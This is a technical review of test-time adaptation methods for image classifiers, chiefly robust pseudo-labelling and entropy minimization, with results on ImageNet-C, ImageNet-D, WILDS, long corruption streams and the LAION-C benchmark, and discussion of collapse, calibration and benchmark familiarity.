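| Parameters of ResNet-50 that RPL changes | mCE on the four held-out corruptions |
|---|---|
| None, with the statistics from training | 69.5 |
| Last layer (2 million) | 60.2 |
| All (26 million) | 51.5 |
| Scales and shifts in batch normalization (about 53,000) | 48.9 |

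The best result came from changing only the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$, which make up 0.2% of the network. Training the last layer gave an mCE of 60.2, no better than updating the means and variances alone. Changing all the parameters worked somewhat better at a lower learning rate, with an mCE of 50.5, but still not as well as changing only $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

Wang and colleagues had already argued for changing few parameters. The training data is no longer available during adaptation, so the weights are the only record of what the network learned, and large changes could erase it. In *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*, Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) had a related intuition that if the early layers can learn to find the same edges in a blurred image as in a sharp one, the later layers should not need to change. Their method,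 BUFR, adapts the earliest block of layers first, then lets the later ones change step by step. For vision transformers, a different family of networks, however, Rusak and colleagues found that changing all the parameters, rather than only the scales and shifts, worked best.

The results also depend on how often the teacher is updated to match the student. With hard pseudo-labels, the mCE on the held-out corruptions was 57.1 when the teacher was never updated, 53.8 when it was updated after each pass, and 50.2 when it was updated after every step. For RPL, the figures were 54.0, 49.7 and 49.2. The robust loss therefore lowers mCE by about four points when the teacher is updated after each pass, but by only one point when it is updated after every step.

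The usual protection against wrong pseudo-labels is to discard labels below a confidence threshold. With one teacher update per pass, a threshold of 0.5 improved hard pseudo-labelling from 53.8 to 51.9, still worse than RPL without a threshold. Thresholds did not improve RPL, and a strict threshold of 0.9 made it worse, presumably because the student had fewer images to learn from.

RPL needs repeated passes to outperform entropy minimization. At the chosen learning rate, entropy minimization was better after one pass, with a score of 50.0 against 51.1 for RPL. After five passes, it had worsened to 53.5, while RPL had improved to 48.9. On these figures, entropy minimization is the better choice for a system that sees each image only once.

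Batch size also mattered, and RPL reached only 53.8 with batches of 16. The learning rate had to be chosen even more carefully. Before adaptation, EfficientNet-L2 had an mCE of 25.5 on the held-out corruptions. RPL lowered it to 21.4 at the best learning rate, but ten times that rate raised it to 58.2, far worse than no adaptation.

### Results on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A

The table gives mCE on the 15 test corruptions.

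| Network | Unadapted | New statistics only | Entropy minimization | RPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 66.6 | 56.8 | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| ResNeXt-101, 3.5 billion images | 51.7 | 51.8 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 38.1 | 35.5 | 34.8 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 28.3 | not tested | 23.0 | 22.0 |

At an mCE of 50.5, ResNet-50 classifies about 60% of the corrupted images correctly, up from 39% before adaptation. RPL's lead over entropy minimization is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because results varied by only a few hundredths of a point across three runs.

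New statistics had not helped the network trained on 3.5 billion images, but self-learning lowered its mCE by almost 11 points. So the benefit of self-learning doesn't come only from correcting means and variances.

EfficientNet-L2's score of 22.0 was a record when the paper appeared. Training for this very large network used 300 million additional images and already included a form of pseudo-labelling. In Rusak's reproduction, which started from a slightly worse mCE of 28.9, RPL cut the average error rate on ImageNet-C from 22.7% to 17.1%. Nearly a quarter of that improvement came from frosted glass, where the error fell from 40.5% to 21.4%.

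Robust training remained useful alongside adaptation. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reached an mCE of 45.4 with new batch normalisation statistics alone, better than the ordinary ResNet-50 after five passes of RPL.

The researchers then applied the same settings to images without artificial corruptions. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, RPL lowered EfficientNet-L2's error from 23.5% to 17.4% and ResNet-50's from 63.8% to 54.1%. New statistics alone had lowered ResNet-50's error to 59.9%. On ImageNet-A, RPL lowered EfficientNet-L2's error from 16.5% to 14.8%. Both EfficientNet-L2 results were records at the time. They are better evidence than the ImageNet-C results that the settings work on other kinds of images, because neither dataset resembles speckle noise or Gaussian blur.

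Entropy minimization, however, did slightly better than RPL on CIFAR10-C, which applies the same kinds of corruption to small images in ten classes. A standard network's error fell from 26.5% to 14.4% with new statistics, 13.7% with RPL and 13.3% with entropy minimization.

### Rival methods and the case for tuning

Rusak and colleagues claimed in 2021 that simple domain adaptation methods can match elaborate ones when researchers tune them properly. If they are right, some of the progress reported for newer methods may come from comparison with badly tuned baselines. They stressed that they were not proposing a new technique. Entropy minimization dates from 2004, and pseudo-labelling was also well known.

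TENT provides the cleanest test because it minimizes the same entropy over the same parameters as their own version. On ResNet-50, TENT's mCE is 53.5, compared with 51.6 for their tuned version. The 53.5 corresponds to the plain error rate of 42.3% that Wang and colleagues reported for classifying the images again after adaptation. The error was 44.0% when TENT classified each batch before learning from it. Wang's group used a learning rate of 0.00025 and batches of 64, following the network's original training settings with few changes. The learning rate may not explain the whole 1.9-point gap, since halving the batch size from 128 to 64 made RPL 0.8 points worse.

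*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced EATA, a successor to TENT that adds a penalty on changes to the weights so that the network stays accurate on clean images. EATA reached 51.2, which is 2.3 points better than TENT but only 0.4 points better than tuned entropy minimization. RPL is 0.7 points better than EATA, but the conditions were not equal, because RPL makes five passes over the images while EATA adapts online as they arrive. Niu's group also tested EATA without resetting the network between corruptions, which is harder than adapting to each corruption separately.

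Comparisons with two other methods are less convincing. Test-time training has the network predict how far an image has been rotated, both during training and while it adapts. On the most severe corruptions, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 66.3% with this method, 62.5% with a single pass of hard pseudo-labelling and 61.9% with RPL. But test-time training adapted to one image at a time, and its network used a different kind of normalization. It also did far better on the contrast corruption, with an error rate of 64.7% against 93.2% for RPL.

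Rusak and colleagues reported an error of 18.0% on CIFAR10-C after self-learning, compared with 24.4% for MT3, a method that prepares a network during training for later adaptation. Self-learning contributed almost nothing to that lead, because their network's error was already 18.6% before adaptation, whereas MT3's was 34.6%. When they rebuilt the network with batch normalization, however, entropy minimization lowered the error from 25.8% to 13.1%.

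Some elaborate methods did beat self-learning. On the most severe corruptions of ImageNet-C, the better method was SLR, from Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021), in *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*. They had noticed that entropy minimization learns little from the images on which the network is most confident, although those predictions are the most trustworthy. In a problem with two classes, the pull is strongest at a confidence of about 82% and fades to zero as confidence approaches 100%. RPL's pull fades there too. A simple version of their alternative, for a top class with probability $p$, is

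$$\ell = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The derivative of this loss with respect to the top class's raw score is always $-1$, so images the model already classifies confidently keep contributing to training. SLR uses a softer version that weights each class by its predicted probability. It also adds a small network in front of the classifier to undo part of the corruption. Another term pushes the average prediction towards a known distribution of classes. This term suits ImageNet-C, where every class has the same number of images, better than images from a camera that mostly records cars.

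Two methods, BUFR and TTT++ (a later development of test-time training), outperformed self-learning on CIFAR10-C. Rusak and colleagues recommended that researchers tune the learning rate, the number of passes and the choice of parameters for every method on the held-out corruptions, and test new methods on the most robust networks available. Researchers could then show that a new method improves on a well-tuned simple one.

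## 2022 to 2026: where adaptation fails and whether ImageNet-C still tests robustness

Rusak and colleagues concluded that self-learning "almost universally improved test-time performance" for the networks and distribution shifts they tried. Their paper also contains the first exceptions, and researchers who later let networks adapt for longer found more serious ones.

### Poor predictions make poor labels

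To test a wider range of shifts, Rusak's group assembled ImageNet-D from DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles. They kept the 164 DomainNet categories that match one or more ImageNet classes. For a picture of a bird, for example, any of ImageNet's 39 bird classes counts as correct. The table gives error rates in percent before and after robust pseudo-labelling (RPL), with the settings tuned on ImageNet-C's held-out corruptions.

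| Style | EfficientNet-L2, before | After | ResNet-50, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 29.2 | 27.9 | 40.1 | 37.3 |
| Paintings | 42.7 | 40.9 | 65.1 | 57.8 |
| Clipart | 45.0 | 37.9 | 76.0 | 63.6 |
| Sketches | 56.4 | 51.5 | 82.0 | 73.0 |
| Infographics | 77.9 | 94.3 | 89.6 | 85.1 |
| Quick line drawings | 98.4 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

RPL raises EfficientNet-L2's error on infographics enough to cancel the gains on other styles. The model's average error over the six styles, with each style's error divided by AlexNet's as in mCE, is 67.2% both before and after RPL.

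Rusak's group suspected that the quality of the pseudo-labels was the problem. On infographics, 78% of EfficientNet-L2's first labels are wrong. Wrong labels presumably do less harm when they are scattered over many classes, because they push the shared parameters in different directions, but on ImageNet-D they often agree. An unadapted ResNet-50 tends to label infographics "website", clipart "comic book" and sketches "envelope". These labels describe the style of the picture instead of the object in it, and training on them reinforces the mistake.

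ImageNet-A is the extreme case because every initial pseudo-label ResNet-50 produces on it is wrong. RPL raised the network's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0% to 0.13%, about what random guessing among 1,000 classes would give.

A poor start can't be the whole explanation, though, because ResNet-50 was worse than EfficientNet-L2 on infographics before adaptation and still improved. The networks also adapted differently: ResNet-50 used batches of 128 and fresh batch normalization statistics, whereas EfficientNet-L2 kept its old statistics and used batches of eight because memory was limited. The paper doesn't separate these causes. Tuning on the other five styles instead of on corruptions made EfficientNet-L2 slightly worse, with an average error of 69.1%.

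*The Entropy Enigma* (2024) casts further doubt on explanations based on individual images. One experiment removed from the dataset the 45% of images on which the network was more certain than average, and others removed images chosen by their initial entropy. The paper concludes that accuracy and entropy on individual images may matter less to the success of entropy minimization than researchers had thought.

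### Group normalization and mixed data

Self-learning also does little for networks with group normalization, which computes means and variances within a single image instead of across a batch. For one such network, a ResNet-50 from the BigTransfer family, RPL lowered the mCE only from 55.0 to 54.4, and entropy minimization raised it to 56.4. The small CIFAR-10 network that barely improved in the comparison with MT3 also used group normalization. When entropy minimization changed all of that network's weights, its average error rose from 18.6% to 20.3%, and its error on Gaussian noise rose from 39.1% to 61.2%.

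Rusak's group also tested shifts outside the laboratory on WILDS, a benchmark of datasets whose test data come from other places, times or batches than the training data. In Camelyon17, the dataset that comes close to the case of the new hospital scanner, a network trained on tissue images from some hospitals has to detect tumours in images from another. Its accuracy rose from 63.1% to 88.0% with new statistics, and to 91.6% with entropy minimization. This is the best evidence in the paper that the methods work on a real shift, although most of the gain came from the statistics alone, and the researchers used labelled images from yet another hospital to choose the settings.

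Adaptation did not improve accuracy on two other WILDS datasets. Accuracy went from 29.7% to 29.4% on microscope images of cells given different genetic treatments, and from 52.9% to about 52% on satellite images. Both test sets mix images from many sources, and one set of scales and offsets cannot suit many different distribution shifts at once. Rusak and colleagues think the mixing caused the failure, and their explanation fits the 2020 result with shuffled corruptions.

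### Overconfidence and forgetting

Both self-learning methods make predictions more confident whether or not they are correct. Rusak's group measured this with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. On ImageNet-C, self-learning raised ResNet-50's calibration error from 2.3 to 10.6 percentage points, and to 18.7 at the highest severity. This matters for any system that passes uncertain cases to a person, because fewer wrong answers look uncertain after adaptation.

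Adapting to severe corruptions also lowers accuracy on clean images. In this test, ResNet-50 scored 74.2% on clean ImageNet before adaptation, 69.8% after adapting to the highest severity with RPL, and 68.0% after doing so with entropy minimization. It lost no accuracy after adapting to the mildest corruptions. The researchers re-estimated the batch normalization statistics on clean images before testing, so the loss comes from the learned scales and shifts.

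### Collapse and the two-point model

The most serious side effect is collapse, in which a network that keeps adapting ends up worse than it started. Rusak and colleagues analysed one form of it with a simplified model. They wrote pseudo-labelling and entropy minimization as a single loss,

$$\ell = -\sum_j \sigma_j\!\left(\frac{f^t(x)}{\tau_t}\right)\log\sigma_j\!\left(\frac{f^s(x)}{\tau_s}\right)$$

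where $f^t$ and $f^s$ are the raw scores of teacher and student, and $\sigma_j$ turns scores into a probability for class $j$. The temperatures $\tau_t$ and $\tau_s$ control how sharp the probabilities are. A low temperature turns a small difference in score into a confident prediction.

The simplified network is a two-class linear classifier, and the analysis follows its raw score on only two images. A score of zero means a probability of 50% for each class. In this model, the network collapses if both scores shrink to zero and stay there.

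The case of a single image shows where the condition comes from. Under entropy minimization teacher and student are the same network, with one score $y$, and for small $y$ the loss is approximately

$$\ell \approx \log 2 - \frac{y^2}{8\tau_s}\left(\frac{2}{\tau_t}-\frac{1}{\tau_s}\right)$$

If the bracket is positive, the loss falls as $y$ moves away from zero, so training drives the score away from collapse. This requires $\tau_s > \tau_t/2$. Pseudo-labelling treats the teacher's output as fixed while the student learns, so the condition becomes $\tau_s > \tau_t$. The teacher must then be more confident than the student at the same score, or training pulls the student's prediction back towards 50%.

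Ordinary entropy minimization, with both temperatures at 1, meets its condition. So does hard pseudo-labelling, which corresponds to a teacher temperature near zero. Soft pseudo-labelling with equal temperatures lies on the boundary, where the two-point model makes no prediction. In experiments on CIFAR10-C, the temperatures at which adaptation helped or harmed roughly matched the prediction.

The proposition rules out only the collapse to zero scores. The proof does not exclude a network that confidently puts every image in the same class, which is just as useless. Entropy minimization satisfies the condition and still failed in the paper's tuning runs. At a learning rate of 0.01, it gave ResNet-50 an mCE on the held-out corruptions of 72.5 after one pass and 131.2 after five, the latter worse than AlexNet. RPL went from 52.5 to 76.3. At a rate a hundred times lower, both methods were still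 improving after five passes. The abstract describes self-learning as "robust to hyperparameter choices", which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The conclusion is more careful and names instability over longer adaptation as an important limitation.

### Adapting for millions of images

The 2022 experiments restarted from the original network for every corruption and severity, but a network processing images from an outdoor camera would not be restarted when fog turns to rain. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested networks on streams of 7.5 million images, with no signal when the conditions changed. Matthias Bethge, another senior author of the 2022 paper, also co-wrote *RDumb*.

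Press and colleagues' benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two ImageNet-C corruptions to each image and slowly strengthens one while weakening the other. They chose the strengths so that an unadapted ResNet-50 stays at about the same accuracy, roughly 34%, 17% or 2% depending on the difficulty. Any fall in accuracy over time is therefore caused by the adaptation. They also ran a shorter test that goes through the 15 corruptions once, each at full severity.

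In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) repeated the sequence from that shorter test 20 times and compared batches of 64 images with batches of 10. The table gives ResNet-50's average accuracy in percent. The first two columns of results come from the 2023 paper and the last two from the 2026 paper, which did not include RPL.

| Method | 15 corruptions, once | CCC, medium difficulty | 15 corruptions, 20 times, batches of 64 | The same, batches of 10 |
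|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 27.9 | 31.4 | 26.9 |
| TENT | 15.6 | 1.4 | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| RPL | 21.8 | 2.7 | – | – |
| EATA | 41.8 | 35.4 | 43.3 | 36.4 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 38.9 | 41.7 | 34.3 |

Plain self-learning fails on long streams. RPL still beat the unadapted network over the 15 corruptions, but its accuracy fell to 2.7% on CCC. The test may have put RPL at a disadvantage, because Press and colleagues ran it at five times the learning rate that Rusak's group had chosen for ResNet-50, with half the batch size. But TENT's accuracy fell even lower, although its learning rate was only a quarter of the one Rusak's group used for entropy minimization.

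RDumb, the baseline that gave the 2023 paper its name, uses EATA's version of entropy minimization, which skips images that are too uncertain or too similar to earlier ones. Instead of penalizing weight changes as EATA does, it restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. Resetting loses little accuracy because the network adapts quickly. On the held-out corruptions, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then slowly declined. Resetting every 2,000 steps instead of every 1,000 barely changed accuracy in the tuning runs (46.4% versus 46.7%).

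Self-learning can still beat an unadapted model over millions of images if something keeps returning the network to its starting point, but this doesn't guarantee a gain for every architecture. With a vision transformer, EATA scored 38.5% on medium CCC, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%. On the hardest streams, a Swin transformer, a related design, scored 9.3% unadapted and 8.0% with RDumb.

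Press and colleagues also found that, without resets, entropy minimization makes the weights grow in every layer. This failure differs from the one in the two-point model, where the scores shrink. The growth can't serve as a warning because it becomes obvious only after accuracy has collapsed.

Sójka and colleagues looked for the cause in the teacher. Many later methods use a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's:

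$$\theta^t_n = \beta\,\theta^t_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^s_n$$

Here $\theta^t_n$ and $\theta^s_n$ are the weights of the teacher and student after step $n$, and $\beta$ is usually 0.999. The original network's share in the teacher is $\beta^n$, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and almost zero after 10,000. Averaging therefore slows but does not stop a feedback loop in which the student's errors enter the teacher, the teacher's labels get worse, and those labels add further errors to the student.

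Adaptation fails less often when $\beta = 1$, which keeps the teacher fixed. In 40 tests across four methods, five datasets and two batch sizes, the usual teacher left accuracy at least one percentage point below that of the unadapted network 21 times, compared with three times for a fixed teacher. On the repeated corruptions with batches of 10, fixing the teacher raised AdaContrast's accuracy from 2.3% to 39.5%.

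This is the opposite of the 2022 finding that the teacher should copy the student after every step. Both results can be right, because the 2022 networks adapted to one corruption for at most a few passes, where speed matters more than stability. A fixed teacher can also reduce accuracy on long streams. With batches of 64, it cut the accuracy of CoTTA, another of the four methods, from 52.8% to 35.4% on the repeated corruptions. But a slowly changing teacher that beat the fixed one over 20 repetitions had fallen well behind it by 100, so a longer test can reverse the ranking from a shorter one.

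### Has web-scale training made ImageNet-C familiar?

The assumption that ImageNet-C's corruptions are new to the network was reasonable for networks trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Many newer networks learn from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, where blurred, grainy and heavily compressed pictures are common. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C*, a paper Brendel co-wrote, that ImageNet-C is therefore no longer out-of-distribution for such networks. The earlier objection to data augmentation was similar, but here the overlap between training images and test corruptions is larger in scale and unintended.

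Their replacement applies six artificial distortions, at five strengths each, to ImageNet validation images:

- mosaic: small pictures of similar average colour replace the tiles of the image
- glitched: strips of the image and its colour channels shift sideways
- vertical lines: short, bent line segments redraw the image
- geometric shapes: hundreds of squares, circles and stars cover it
- stickers: small patches from other photographs cover it
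- luminance checkerboard: neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker

The task is also simpler than ImageNet-C's because it has only 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair. The dataset has 273 images per category and about 131,000 distorted images in total.

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that these images are less familiar. They searched LAION and easily found pictures that resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. The networks they tested also did worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, and they differed more from each other. The network results are weak evidence by themselves, because the researchers had set the highest strength of each distortion so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess.

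The third measure is the distance between two sets of images, calculated from the means and covariances of the features that a trained network extracts from each. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C's greater distance supports the argument, but a set can be far from LAION on average and still contain images that closely resemble some in LAION. The nearest-example distance that Mintun and colleagues used would be a better test.

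Earlier work on image style suggests caution about attributing the high scores to familiarity. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), including Rusak and Brendel, studied CLIP, a network that learns to match web images with their captions. They removed training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own images are. Networks trained on the rest lost little accuracy and still generalized far better than comparable networks trained on ImageNet, so high similarity alone cannot explain CLIP's results. Li and colleagues cite this paper and a 2024 follow-up as evidence that style benchmarks overlap with LAION. That overlap may well exist, but the 2023 result shows that finding it alongside a high score does not prove that it caused the score. *LAION-C* does not include the equivalent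 experiment for corruptions, which would train a network on web images after removing the blurred, noisy and compressed ones.

ImageNet-C also still has some use for comparing networks. Among 40 networks that scored at least 60% on it, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's tau) was 0.66. Ignoring ties, about 83% of pairs of networks rank in the same order on both benchmarks.

### People and networks on the new distortions

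The benchmark might be this hard because the distortions destroy the information needed to recognize the objects. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H, a large vision transformer, on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the same six distortions. They also tested 58 vision models without such training, and 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw 600 images for 2.5 seconds each, for a total of 11,400 trials. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the five distortion strengths. Guessing would give about 6%.

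| Distortion | ViT-H | ViT-H, fine-tuned | Best listed network without fine-tuning | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 55.3 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 40.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 35.7 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 63.4 |

Fine-tuning shows that most of the distorted images can still be classified. At the highest strength of vertical lines, it raised ViT-H's accuracy from 19.4% to 90.0%. Li and colleagues warn against training on LAION-C to improve a network, since that would repeat the problem they set out to fix.

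On LAION-C, the best networks matched the best people on glitched images and vertical lines, did worse on mosaics, and did far better on the other three distortions. Each participant saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person on each is the best of about six. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that people did much better than networks on nearly every distortion they tested. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet averaged 19.9% on LAION-C, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 67.5% for the best network. Li and colleagues also tested two chatbots, GPT-4o, which scored 54.1%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 50.2%. Newer models have since superseded both.

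High accuracy did not make the networks see as people do. To compare their mistakes, Li and colleagues used error consistency,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images that a person and a network both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If both are right half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and an actual agreement of 70% gives $\kappa = 0.4$. The networks reached at most about 0.45 with people, similar to older networks in earlier studies.

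Some of the networks' advantage probably comes from the background. At the highest strength, stickers cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that networks classify these images from the scenery that remains visible, such as the water around a boat. A network can outperform every human participant on these images without recognizing the object.
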